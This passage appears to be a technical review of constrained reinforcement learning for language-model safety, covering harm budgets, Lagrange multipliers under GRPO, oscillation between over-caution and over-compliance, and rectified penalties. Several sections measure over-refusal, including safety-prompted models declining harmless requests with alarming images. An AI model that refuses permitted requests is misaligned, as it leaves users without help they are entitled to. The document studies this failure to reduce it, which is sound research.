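With standard GRPO, calibrated budgets led to slightly more harm than no budget, which gave 8.9% over three seeds. λ_h climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 while the estimated harm stayed at 0.15 to 0.21. Exact cancellation would have left harm unchanged. But with the penalty passed through the map, the score is 1 − p − λ_h·m(p), and at λ_h = 4 the mapped scores dominate the comparison within the group. Raising λ_h would then make answers harder to distinguish without increasing the pressure to reduce harm, which is the problem Han found when the map entered the base reward.

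Dividing by the batch's standard deviation weakens the multiplier's effect without cancelling it. Suppose half the prompts in a batch are harmful and the scores in each half initially have the same variance. Raising λ_h from 0 to 4 multiplies the harmful prompts' scores by 5, but it also raises the batch's standard deviation. The harmful prompts' advantages therefore grow only 1.39-fold, and no value of λ_h can raise them more than 1.41-fold, while the legitimate prompts' advantages shrink to 28% of their original size. With this normalization, harm was nearly the same with and without budgets, and on Jev, tighter budgets no longer gave lower harm.

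*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the unscaled advantage as part of Dr. GRPO. In Han's experiments, it lets the multiplier scale the update on harmful prompts by 1 + λ_h, as intended, but the result without a budget is much worse, at 13.3%. Standard deviations of probabilities are below 0.5, so not dividing by them makes every update less than half as large. Some of the later gain from λ_h may only compensate for these smaller updates, although Han reports that the budget still had an effect at three times the learning rate.

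Normalizing each objective first, as Girgis and colleagues recommend, gave the least harm. It also moved the model about twice as far from the reference in KL divergence as the unscaled version did. On harmful prompts, the normalized version is roughly standard GRPO with the advantages multiplied by 1 + λ_h. Comparing it with standard GRPO that puts a constant extra weight on harmful prompts would therefore be a natural control, separating the benefit of a changing multiplier from the benefit of weighting those prompts more heavily.

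### Distorting the scores on purpose

To test the three predicted states, Han changed the level of Jev's probabilities without changing their order. Taking them to the power 0.3 raises them (0.02 becomes 0.31), and cubing them lowers them (0.5 becomes 0.125). Han fed the distorted scores only into the control channel. These runs used the unscaled advantage.

| Scores in the control channel | Average estimated harm on labeled answers | Final λ_h / λ_r, one seed | Harm, one seed | Harm, three seeds |
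|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.46 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 0.16 | 1.42 / 0.45 | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Isotonic map | 0.25 | 1.84 / 0.00 | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Cubed | 0.05 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 12.2% | 12.2% |

All three seeds ended in the predicted state in every row. This is the clearest result in the paper because the outcome followed the average while the ranking of the answers never changed.

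Cubing the scores was the worse error because it switched the constraint off and left harm as high as without a budget. Inflating them pushed both multipliers to the cap of 10, so the budget no longer affected the outcome. The resulting model was still about as safe as the one trained on unchanged scores, probably because the penalties on harm and refusal offset each other. If only the harm score had been inflated, the model might have become much more cautious.

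Some of the isotonic map's improvement on Jev, from 7.5% to 5.8%, could come from a stricter effective budget. On the held-out half of the labels, the mapped scores averaged 0.25 and the labels 0.21, so the map overestimated harm by 0.04. By Han's formula, this makes a budget of 0.10 act like one of 0.06.

### Three budgets and two fixed weights

Han then varied the harm budget, using Jev's unchanged scores, the unscaled advantage and one seed.

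| Training | Harm on test prompts | Estimated harm at the end of training | λ_h at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 12.2% | 0.23 | 0 |
| Budget of 20% | 12.0% | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Budget of 10% | 7.6% | 0.12 | 1.42 |
| Budget of 5% | 6.5% | 0.09 | 3.78 |
| Fixed weight of 2 | 8.1% | 0.09 | 2 |
| Fixed weight of 1.42 | 12.0% | – | 1.42 |

Tighter budgets reduced harm, but the model's harm rate didn't match the budget the developer set. With a budget of 20%, λ_h peaked at 0.98, returned to zero by step 53 and had no lasting effect. With a budget of 5%, λ_h was still rising when training stopped, and harm was above the budget in both training and testing. A 120-step run did settle at this budget.

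The fixed weights come from the 10% run, in which λ_h peaked at 2.0 and ended at about 1.4. A constant weight of 2 did about as well as the budget, but 1.42 did no better than no penalty. Han concludes that a fixed weight can match the budget, but that a developer would need the constrained run to find it. The weight also didn't transfer between scorers, since a constant λ_h of 2 gave 8.1% with Jev but 9.7% with the open readout.

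The two weights multiply the update on harmful prompts by 3 and 2.42, a difference of about a quarter, yet harm differed by a surprisingly large amount, almost 4 percentage points. A larger weight early in training may matter more than the final weight. The difference could also be due to chance, because each weight was used in only one run, and repeating the 10% budget on a different type of GPU changed harm from 7.6% to 8.3%.

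### One seed with almost no effect

The 10% budget with Jev's unchanged scores reduced harm from 12.2% to 7.6% in one seed, from 10.8% to 5.1% in another, and from 10.0% to 9.8% in the third. Han gives an average reduction of 3.5 points, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 4.6 from resampling the test prompts.

That interval is calculated over prompts, and Verma (2026) warns in *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, that such intervals don't cover the spread between seeds. An interval calculated from the three seeds' reductions runs from an increase of about 4 points to a reduction of about 11, so these seeds alone can't rule out that the raw budget has no effect on average.

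Han links the size of the effect to the estimated harm early in training. Early estimates of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.36 led to average multipliers of 1.33, 1.60 and 2.36, and to reductions of 0.2, 4.6 and 5.7 points, respectively. This ordering fits Han's explanation, which would mean that the multiplier never grows large enough in a run that happens to look safe at the start. With the isotonic map, the three-seed average implies that harm in the weak seed fell to about 6.5%, which is some evidence that the raw scores caused the weak result.

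### Over-refusal and the safety prompt

The calibrated models refused 1–2% of 400 legitimate requests. Accuracy on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, stayed close to the untrained model's 79.0%. The models reduced harm without refusing every attack. With a 10% budget on Jev, the model refused 51.3% of harmful requests and gave harmful answers to 7.6%. Its responses to the other 41% or so were neither refusals nor harmful.

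A hundred of the 400 requests come from *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of harmless requests with alarming pictures. In one, the user asks whether to put "it" in a cage, with a photograph of a girl holding a parrot. With only 100 prompts, over-refusal rates of 3% and 5% differ by two answers. The labels also aren't entirely clear-cut, since for 9% of the benchmark's samples, most of the human reviewers thought an AI couldn't answer without providing harmful content.

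Much of the case for training the model, rather than just instructing it, rests on these 100 prompts. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0%, and to 12.4% on HADES, about the same as calibrated training. But the instructed model refused 25 of the 100 MOSSBench prompts, compared with 4 for the calibrated model. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) reports a similar effect in three other vision-language models, which declined questions about ordinary images when instructed to be cautious but answered the same questions without that instruction.

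On the other 300 legitimate requests, which come from MSSBench, the difference almost disappears. The instructed model's overall refusal rate of 7.3% implies about 4 refusals there, and the trained models refused fewer than 3. Han also took the legitimate training prompts from MOSSBench, so the trained model was trained on the kind of request where it did much better. Training clearly helped with harmless requests that look dangerous, but it is less certain that it would help as much with kinds of borderline request absent from training.

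### Other judges and a human audit

Qwen3.8-Max labeled the answers used to fit the map and also judged the test answers. Calibration could therefore have brought the model closer to Qwen's labels without making it safer by other judges' standards. In one of several checks, Han fitted a map to labels from Llama-3.3-70B instead. With the unscaled advantage, this map gave 6.6% harm over three seeds, compared with 6.1% for the original map.

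A second judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, received the images as well as the text. It labeled more answers harmful, but the main comparisons held. By its labels, calibrating the open readout lowered harm from 20.8% to 12.6% in one seed. Harm under the 10% budget on Jev was 15.0%, so whether that model met its budget depends on the judge, as it did for HIPO.

One human annotator also labeled 200 answers without seeing either judge's verdict. The text judge agreed well with the annotator, with a Cohen's κ of 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). It was right about 81% of the answers it called harmful and caught 72% of those the annotator called harmful. The image-reading judge was right about only 54%, so its higher rates probably overstate harm. Han used the 200 labels to project harm rates for every model:

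| Model | Projected harm |
|---|---|
| Jev, no budget | 13.4% |
| Jev, budget of 20% | 12.9% |
| Jev, budget of 10% | 9.1% |
| Jev, budget of 5% | 8.2% |
| Jev, budget of 10% with isotonic map | 7.2% |
| Open readout, raw budgets | 13.6% |
| Open readout, calibrated budgets | 8.2% |

The models rank in the same order as with the text judge. One person's 200 labels are weak evidence for small differences between models, but the drop from 13.6% to 8.2% is close to the drop measured with the text judge for the same pair.

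### A larger model

Han also trained an 8-billion-parameter model that met the harm budget from the start. The calibrated multipliers correctly stayed at zero, while with raw scores the budgets raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%. Calibration prevented this increase, but the model had no excess harm to remove. The evidence that budgets reduce harm therefore comes from a 2-billion-parameter model, and mostly from 80-step runs.

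## Oscillation between over-caution and over-compliance

Eighty steps is a short run for judging whether a multiplier is stable. When λ reacts late, training can cycle. Harm rises above the budget, λ climbs only afterwards, and the model starts to refuse too much. λ then falls slowly, and by the time the model complies again, λ is too low to hold harm down. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem of Lagrangian training, in which violations alternate with overly conservative policies. Experiments on simulated robots show these swings clearly. The mechanism could also affect language models trained with GRPO, but none of the GRPO safety runs described so far shows a complete cycle.

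### Why λ overshoots

Let x be the share of borderline requests that a model complies with, and let the limit on x be 0.3. The reward is x, so the Lagrangian is x − λ(x − 0.3). If λ is below 1, the best x is 1, or full compliance. If λ is above 1, the best x is 0, or full refusal. A share of 0.3 is optimal only when λ is exactly 1, and every other share is then equally good.

Suppose the model jumps to the best x at every step and the dual update has a step size of 0.1. λ rises by 0.07 whenever the model complies and falls by 0.03 whenever it refuses, so it stays near 1. The model complies fully on three steps out of ten and refuses everything on the other seven. Its compliance averages exactly 0.3, but a developer deploys a single checkpoint, which either complies fully or refuses everything. With a limit of 0.10, the model would comply on only one step in ten, so a checkpoint picked at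 random would probably be over-cautious.

Real training moves the model gradually, which adds a delay. Compliance keeps rising while λ is below 1, even after compliance has passed 0.3. Once compliance is above 0.3, λ rises until compliance falls back to that level. By then λ is above 1 and at its peak, so the penalty keeps pushing the model toward refusal.

A tight budget prolongs the over-cautious phase. With Han's step size of 0.5 and budget of 0.10, λ climbs from 0 to 4 in 20 steps if half the answers are harmful, then takes 80 steps to return to 0 if none are. If the right value were 1, the penalty would be too high for 60 of those 80 steps.

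### The optimistic primal-dual method

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) studies almost the same case. A policy chooses between two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and may give the first at most 30% of the time. The reference policy also gives the first answer 30% of the time, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 discourages moving away from the reference policy. The solution is to stay at the reference policy, with λ at 1. Both step sizes are 0.6.

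At each update, the optimistic method first predicts the next policy and the next λ from the previous step's information. It then updates the actual policy using the predicted λ, and the actual λ using the cost of the predicted policy. This lets λ respond to the policy's predicted change.

In their plot, the standard method keeps oscillating while the optimistic method converges. The table shows results calculated with their settings. The calculation starts from the reference policy with λ = 0 and uses natural-gradient policy steps, as their algorithm does.

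| Step | Standard: first answer | Standard: λ | Optimistic: first answer | Optimistic: λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.00 | 30% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.78 | 66% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.19 | 31% | 1.52 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.97 | 15% | 1.14 |
| 20 | 1% | 1.12 | 22% | 0.75 |
| 25 | 2% | 0.24 | 39% | 0.83 |
| 30 | 34% | 0.00 | 36% | 1.12 |
| 35 | 82% | 0.88 | 26% | 1.10 |

The standard method starts with a suitable policy, moves away from it because λ is too low, and then repeats the same swing about every 30 steps. The optimistic method also overshoots at first, but its swings shrink.

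The result for the standard method depends on the order of the updates. In this calculation, the dual update uses the compliance rate from before the policy update, and the swings near the solution grow by about 2% per step. If λ is updated first and the policy update uses the new value, the swings shrink by about 1.5% per step. A GRPO run that trains on a batch and then adjusts λ from the same batch matches the first case. Adjusting λ before the policy update would remove one step of delay without extra computation.

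Li and colleagues prove that the optimistic method's final policy, not just the average over the run, approaches the solution, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor per step. The theorem's main assumptions are that some policy stays strictly within every limit, rewards are bounded, and the reference policy gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. It also requires suitable step sizes and exact updates over all possible policies.

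For a neural network with approximate updates, they prove only that the policy ends up in a neighborhood of the best policy the network can represent. This version also assumes that the log-probabilities of answers change smoothly with the network's parameters. The size of the neighborhood depends on the update errors and on the probability of the least likely answer. That probability can be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ when answers are long, so the bound is probably too loose to be useful for a real language model. The theorem also assumes that λ weights the raw scores, so it doesn't cover GRPO's normalization.

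In their language-model experiment, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with PPO and Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. They applied optimism only to the dual update, replacing the latest gradient gₜ with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. If the excess cost falls from 0.4 to 0.2, for example, the standard update still raises the multiplier, while the optimistic one leaves it unchanged. The optimistic run met the safety constraint, and the standard run ended less safe. However, they chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, so the experiment shows that optimism helps with an unstable run, not that ordinary runs are unstable.

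### How GRPO's normalization changes the cycle

When normalization cancels λ, as it did on Han's harmful prompts, λ keeps growing but can't cause a cycle because it doesn't affect the policy. If the training mix later changed so that λ began to affect some groups, the full accumulated penalty would apply at once. With Han's settings, a λ of 4.7 would take 94 harmless steps to return to zero.

When reward and cost conflict, weighting them before normalizing makes the policy respond to λ more like a switch. In the earlier four-answer example, one increase in the cost weight caused most of the drop in the harmful answer's advantage, and with two answers per group, λ can only reverse their ranking. As a result, λ can rise far past the value at which the policy reacts, and it must fall back to that value before the policy reacts again.

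Normalizing before weighting, as Girgis and colleagues recommend, makes the response more even. But if λ multiplies the normalized cost directly, as in HIPO, a large λ still produces a strong push toward refusal. In the one-variable case, the push on x is 1 − λ, or −3 at λ = 4. Dividing by 1 + λ, as Safe RLHF and in effect Constrained GRPO do, reduces the push to −0.6.

Separate normalization also amplifies rare costs. Near a tight budget, this makes the policy react more strongly to λ and more likely to overshoot into refusal. The effect is very small in groups as small as Han's.

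GRPO can also slow the return from refusal. If a model complies with a type of request only 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight contain both a compliant answer and a refusal, so the helpfulness reward can rarely reinforce compliance on those requests. Meanwhile, λ keeps falling, and by the time the model starts complying again, it may be too low.

### Simulated robots and hybrid trucks

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides some of the clearest evidence of oscillation. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues trained simulated robots on four navigation tasks, using PPO with a multiplier, λ, and a cost limit of 25. λ oscillated noticeably with the plain dual update. They also tested a PI controller, which sets λ from both the current and accumulated violations. The table gives the best return while under the limit, and the share of training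 time spent over the limit after first reaching it.

| Task | Plain update: return | Plain update: time over limit | PI controller: return | PI controller: time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | – | Never reached the limit |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

The PI controller gave smoother λ curves on all four tasks but better results on only two. It had only one setting, and according to the printed formulas, its accumulated term was 350 times smaller than the plain update's step size. Some of the smoothness may therefore come from slower changes to λ, which would also help explain why the controller never reached the limit on Goal.

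The time a run spends over the limit doesn't measure the size of its swings, because a run that hovered very close to the limit would also be over it about half the time.

On these tasks, return rises almost linearly with cost, as reward does with compliance in the one-variable example. With a linear trade-off, the best policy jumps from one extreme to the other as λ passes a single value. Language-model training covers many prompts, and refusing probably becomes better at different values of λ for different prompts. Average harm would then fall more gradually as λ rises, which should make cycles milder.

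Oscillation can also come from bad cost estimates. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to inaccurate predictions of future cost early in training, especially when an algorithm reuses data from older policies. GRPO has no critic to make such predictions, but a grader whose errors change during training could have a similar effect.

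When GRPO is used for control, results can oscillate even when the multiplier barely changes. Rownak and colleagues trained their single-objective truck controller with a version of GRPO that adds a bonus for trips that end inside the charge band and a penalty for those that miss it. The share of trips ending inside the band rose to 60–80% by update 400, then stayed high but kept fluctuating until update 800. The multiplier λ stayed near its cap of 350 for most of training, so it can't have driven these fluctuations. Rownak and colleagues attribute them to sampled trips landing just inside or just outside a very narrow band.

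λ stayed high because their rule lowers it only when all 48 trips in a batch succeed. Even if each trip succeeded 95% of the time independently, that would happen in only about 9% of batches. The cap therefore acted as the penalty weight, and its value mattered a great deal. In runs with one seed, 39.8% of trips succeeded late in training with a cap of 100, 79.7% with 350 and 49.2% with 1,000. They attribute the drop at 1,000 to noisier gradients, which is a different problem from a late response.

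### Clinical agents

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) tests language models as general practitioners on 2,428 cases based on real consultations. The model can question and examine a simulated patient and order tests. It must then either diagnose and treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. Treating a patient who needs a specialist resembles over-compliance, and referring a patient unnecessarily resembles over-caution.

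The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with plain GRPO and with Constrained GRPO. They capped the safety multiplier at 6, explaining that it would otherwise grow large and destabilize training.

| Model | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals | Correct choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 89.6% | 21.1% | 47.4% |
| GRPO | 83.6% | 28.5% | 48.7% |
| Constrained GRPO | 82.1% | 26.1% | 51.0% |

The reported instability is probably not the refusal–compliance cycle. The safety budget is zero and the cost can't be negative, so the dual update can raise λ but never lower it. Because about half of the final choices are still wrong after training, λ would rise to its cap and then act as a fixed weight. A large λ also makes the updates larger, which could destabilize training without any cycle. The paper doesn't show λ over time or a run without the cap.

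The cost also combines missed and unnecessary referrals, so λ penalizes over-caution and over-compliance equally. Training with plain GRPO reduced missed referrals and increased unnecessary ones, but this before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether the model oscillated during training. Constrained GRPO did slightly better than plain GRPO on both, but its lead is uncertain because each overall score has a standard error of 2.3 points.

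### Language-model safety

The few published λ curves from language-model safety training show at most one main correction. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers rather than with GRPO, λ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls once the cost is under it. Training began from a model already trained with λ fixed at 2 and took only 20 steps, so a second cycle had little time to appear.

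*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) comes closer to showing over-caution and its correction. It trains steering vectors, which change a model's behavior when added to its internal activations. Pushing for more refusals of harmful requests also made the model refuse more harmless ones. A multiplier on false refusals rose over the first 150 steps, correcting this, and then stabilized. However, the curves average three behaviors, which could hide swings that happened at different times.

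The GRPO safety runs provide even less evidence of repeated swings. In HIPO and under Han's 10% harm budget, λ rose and then fell, with no second cycle reported. CARGO-VL's λ values are unpublished.

These runs don't rule out oscillation either. Han's standard run lasts only as long as λ would take to fall from 4 to 0. A proper test would run for several hundred steps and plot λ, harm and over-refusal together for each seed. Averaging over seeds can hide cycles that are out of phase, and measuring only at the end of training captures a single point in the cycle.

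### Slower steps, moving averages and caps

The simplest remedy is a smaller dual step. In the two-action example with the standard update order, the swings die out near the solution if the dual step size is cut from 0.6 to below about 0.24, because the KL penalty then damps them faster than λ amplifies them. At 0.2, they still take almost 300 steps to halve. A smaller step also makes λ slower to respond to violations. With Han's budget and 50% harm, cutting the step size from 0.5 to 0.05 would mean λ takes 200 steps to reach 4 instead of 20. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that violations continue while λ is rising.

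Moving averages reduce noise but add to the delay that causes the cycle. HIPO's dual update, for example, uses scores that are on average nine updates old. This delay matters little if λ changes very slowly, but it is more likely to cause overshooting with a larger dual step.

Capping λ limits how over-cautious the model can become and how long it takes to recover. With Han's settings, λ would take 200 harmless steps to fall from 10 to zero, but only 40 to fall from 2. But if the cap is too low, λ stops at the cap and the model stays over budget.

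### PID controllers, optimistic updates and augmented Lagrangians

The plain dual update adds up past violations, so λ stays high after the violations stop. PID control, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied to multipliers in 2020, adds two terms:

λₜ = max(0, K_P·eₜ + K_I·Σe + K_D·Δeₜ)

Here eₜ is the current cost minus the budget, Σe is the accumulated excess, and Δeₜ is the latest increase in cost. Each K sets the strength of its term. The first term responds to the current violation, and the last term raises λ while the cost is rising. A PI controller leaves out the last term.

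Suppose K_I is 0.5, K_P is 2, the budget is 0.10 and half the answers are harmful at each of 20 steps. The accumulated term reaches 4.0 and the current violation adds 0.8, so λ is 4.8. If harm then drops to zero, λ falls to 3.75 in one step, whereas the plain update would lower λ only from 4.0 to 3.95. But λ also responds faster to noise. At a true harm rate of 10%, a rate measured on 16 independent answers has a standard deviation of 0.075, so K_P·eₜ has a standard deviation of 0.15.

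An optimistic dual update has the same effect as a PI controller. It takes the usual step plus a multiple of the latest change in the violation, so λ rises less when the violation is shrinking. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that this update is closely equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a quadratic penalty for missing the limit.

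The one-variable example shows why the quadratic penalty helps. The objective becomes

x − λ(x − 0.3) − (c/2)(x − 0.3)²

With the penalty, the best x near the solution is 0.3 + (1 − λ)/c. For c = 2, it is 0.35 at λ = 0.9 and 0.25 at λ = 1.1, compared with 1 and 0 without the penalty. At λ = 1, the best x is exactly 0.3. The penalty therefore makes x change gradually with λ instead of jumping, without moving the solution.

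In GRPO, a developer could approximate this by weighting the cost with max(0, λ + c(Ĉ − d)), where Ĉ is the measured average cost and d is the budget. But this method, like PID and optimistic updates, changes only the weight on the cost, so if normalization cancels λ, it cancels these changes too.

A larger c damps oscillation more, but if c is too large, training becomes very sensitive to the cost and needs smaller policy steps. The equivalence that Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove also requires a single first-order policy step per dual update, so it doesn't hold for CARGO-VL, which makes four policy updates per dual update. For such cases, they recommend using the augmented Lagrangian directly.

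Zhang, Yang and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian with a network that predicts a separate multiplier for every state. A similar network that predicts a multiplier for each prompt could address a weakness of average constraints, which allow harm to concentrate on a few topics. But a shared network can make oscillation worse, because raising the multiplier for one state also raises it for similar states that may be safe. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reduce this effect by training the network toward a calculated target instead of applying the dual update to its parameters. With a multiplier network, GRPO would again need a second trained network, though it could be smaller than a critic.

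### Disturbance rejection and checkpoint selection

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from engineering. ADRC estimates how much of the change in cost comes from noise and other effects outside the controller's model, and adjusts λ to compensate. PID multipliers are a special case of the paper's update rule.

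They also replace the fixed budget with a target that tightens gradually. If harm starts at 50% and isn't changing, the final budget is 10%, and the tightening rate is 0.1 per step, the target is

0.10 + 0.40(1 + 0.1t)e^(−0.1t)

This gives about 39% at step 10, 26% at step 20 and 14% at step 40. λ then builds up less while the model is still far from its final budget, but this allows more harm early in training.

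On simulated control benchmarks, the method reduced violation rates by up to 74% and average costs by up to 67%. A formula gives a minimum estimator setting that guarantees stability, but it depends on bounds on how quickly the cost can change. Nobody knows these bounds for a language model, so developers would still have to tune the controller.

Spoor and colleagues question whether stability during training should be the main goal, since developers can choose the best checkpoint afterwards. Their argument suits language models, because harmful answers generated during training do no direct damage if nobody receives them. A developer could let λ oscillate and keep a checkpoint that meets the limits on both harm and over-refusal. The developer would need to measure both rates on many checkpoints and test the chosen one on fresh prompts, since the best of many noisy scores usually overstates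 a checkpoint's true performance.

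## Fixed and rectified penalties in place of a learned multiplier

With controllers or smaller steps, the multiplier still changes during training. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for dropping it. They train with PPO and critics, as Dai and colleagues did for Safe RLHF, but replace the cost model with a classifier and the dual update with a rectified penalty. This penalty has a constant weight and applies only while the average cost is over budget.

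### Two objections to Safe RLHF

The first objection is that a cost model trained on comparisons can label safe answers unsafe. When annotators compare two harmless answers, they must mark one as more harmful, which raises its cost. Pandit and colleagues illustrate this with five answers to a prompt, which give ten comparisons but only five safety labels. Suppose annotators keep ranking one safe answer as more harmful than another whose cost is −0.9. With two comparisons per label, the best-fitting cost for the answer ranked more harmful is about +0.1, on the unsafe side of zero.

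This calculation doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, in which every comparison comes with a safety label for each of its two answers. The number of labels then grows with the number of comparisons, and redoing the calculation on that basis gives a cost of −0.45, which counts as safe.

On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data, the Safe RLHF cost model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 58%, far below the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues had reported for their cost models. Because it flagged nearly everything, the model seems more likely to have a misplaced zero point than to be unable to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues' own classifier, which used the same training data, flagged only 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones.

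For policy training, the team fine-tuned the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat into a classifier that outputs a probability of harm, using 2,500 prompt–answer pairs that people had labeled safe or unsafe. The training data includes harmless answers with alarming words because the Safe RLHF model had flagged such answers, including one that advised a character to call a locksmith.

The second objection is that the dual update adds settings to tune and can destabilize training. Its usual theoretical guarantee also covers only an average over the policies produced during training, whereas a developer deploys one model. Li, Ju and Shroff's optimistic method extends the guarantee to a single policy, but only if the updates are exact.

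### A penalty that stops at the budget

The rectified objective, with a fixed weight ρ, is

maximize E[r] − ρ·max(0, E[c] − d)

In the one-variable example from the previous section, the objective with a rectified penalty is x − ρ·max(0, x − 0.3), for x between 0 and 1. Its slope is 1 below 0.3 and 1 − ρ above it, so the best x is exactly 0.3 for any ρ above 1. A linear penalty with ρ above 1 would instead drive x to 0. With the rectified penalty, the developer only has to exceed a minimum weight instead of finding the right one.

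Training in finite steps can still overshoot. Suppose each step changes x by 0.01 times the slope, and ρ is 20. When x reaches 0.305, the penalty switches on and a single step takes x down to 0.115. The penalty then switches off, and x needs 19 steps to climb back to 0.305. Over the cycle, x averages 0.21, well under the limit. With ρ = 2, x alternates between 0.305 and 0.295.

In both cases the weight on the cost averages 1 over time, which is the multiplier a dual update is meant to find. The rectified penalty has no memory, so it can't stay high long after the violations stop, but a large ρ can still make the model over-cautious. PPO's clipping would limit the size of each drop.

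### How much the guarantee certifies

A penalty is exact if its best solutions are the same as those of the constrained problem. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a rectified penalty is exact if its weight is at least the largest optimal multiplier. Strictly speaking, the weight should exceed that multiplier, because in the example every x from 0.3 to 1 ties at ρ = 1. The kink at the budget is essential for exactness. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as a squared one, typically become exact only as the weight goes to infinity. In the example, a squared penalty with a weight of 20 settles at x = 0.325.

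The developer doesn't know the optimal multiplier in advance. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses a weight of 5 because it worked in experiments, and describes the theoretical bound as intractable to estimate. For a chat model with a single harm budget, the developer can calculate a rough bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the budget is a 10% harm rate, a model that refuses everything scores at least 0.10λ on the Lagrangian. At the optimal λ, no policy can score above 1, so λ is at most 10, and any fixed weight above 10 is exact. This bound ignores the KL penalty, and it fails if a second budget rules out refusing everything.

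Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee than exactness. If rewards never exceed R_max in absolute value and ρ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy for their objective exceeds the budget by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best constrained policy. This assumes that the best constrained policy's average reward isn't negative. Without that assumption, the proof needs ρ to be at least 2R_max/ε.

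Their training run used a weight of 20 and clipped reward scores at 50, which gives an ε of 2.5. Because the cost is a probability, no policy could exceed a sensible budget by that much, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. An ε of 0.05 would need a weight of 1,000. They acknowledge that they don't use R_max to choose the weight and that their constraint holds only on average.

The listed budgets of −0.4 and −0.5 are also puzzling. A probability always exceeds a negative budget, so the penalty would never switch off and would be an ordinary linear penalty. If the sign is reversed, as in Dai and colleagues' paper, the budget allows an average harm probability of 0.4 or 0.5, which is very loose.

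"Certifiable" therefore describes an ideal optimum, measured by the classifier's own scores. It doesn't describe the trained model.

### Results against Safe RLHF

Human evaluators nonetheless judged only 17 of the trained model's answers to the 200 JailbreakBench prompts unsafe, compared with 86 for Safe RLHF. In a second experiment on JailbreakBench, Pandit and colleagues swapped the cost model and the training method separately. WildGuard is an outside safety classifier.

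| Cost model | Constraint method | Safe | Safe and helpful | Safe according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | Multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | Rectified penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The penalty helped with both cost models, adding 20.5 percentage points of safety with the new classifier. This is the best evidence in the penalty's favor, but the experiment includes no linear penalty with a weight of 20, so the gain could come from the heavy weight instead of the rectification. A multiplier tuned to Safe RLHF's wide cost scale would also respond more slowly to costs between 0 and 1.

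A test of other weights suggests that the penalty wasn't exact in practice. An exact penalty would have the same solution at weights of 20 and 30, but at 30 helpfulness fell considerably, although every plotted answer was in the safe region. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreaks remained unsafe. The team concedes that the right weight depends on the task.

Human evaluators also compared answers to 1,172 prompts. The table gives the new model's win rates, with ties counted as half. SACPO trains on preference pairs for safety and helpfulness in turn, and P-SACPO is a variant.

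| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| SACPO | 60.0% | 51.9% |
| P-SACPO | 57.4% | 51.3% |

The abstract's figure of about 60% for both qualities combines results against different opponents. The lead in harmlessness over the two SACPO models is slight. Over-refusal doesn't seem to explain the safety gains, since people counted 225 correct non-refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, compared with 221 for Safe RLHF.

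### Limits on more than the average

A rectified penalty on the average cost still permits the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described. In their example, two answers with costs of −10 and +5 average −2.5, which meets a budget of 0, so the penalty is zero. Their 2024 method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), sets negative costs to zero before averaging. The costs become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one.

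RePO uses only the helpfulness reward for safe answers, and both that reward and the cost for unsafe ones. Its penalty weight λ rises with the average rectified cost, up to a cap. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, λ never falls, even after violations stop. Because a language model always has some chance of giving an unsafe answer, λ would reach the cap in a long enough run.

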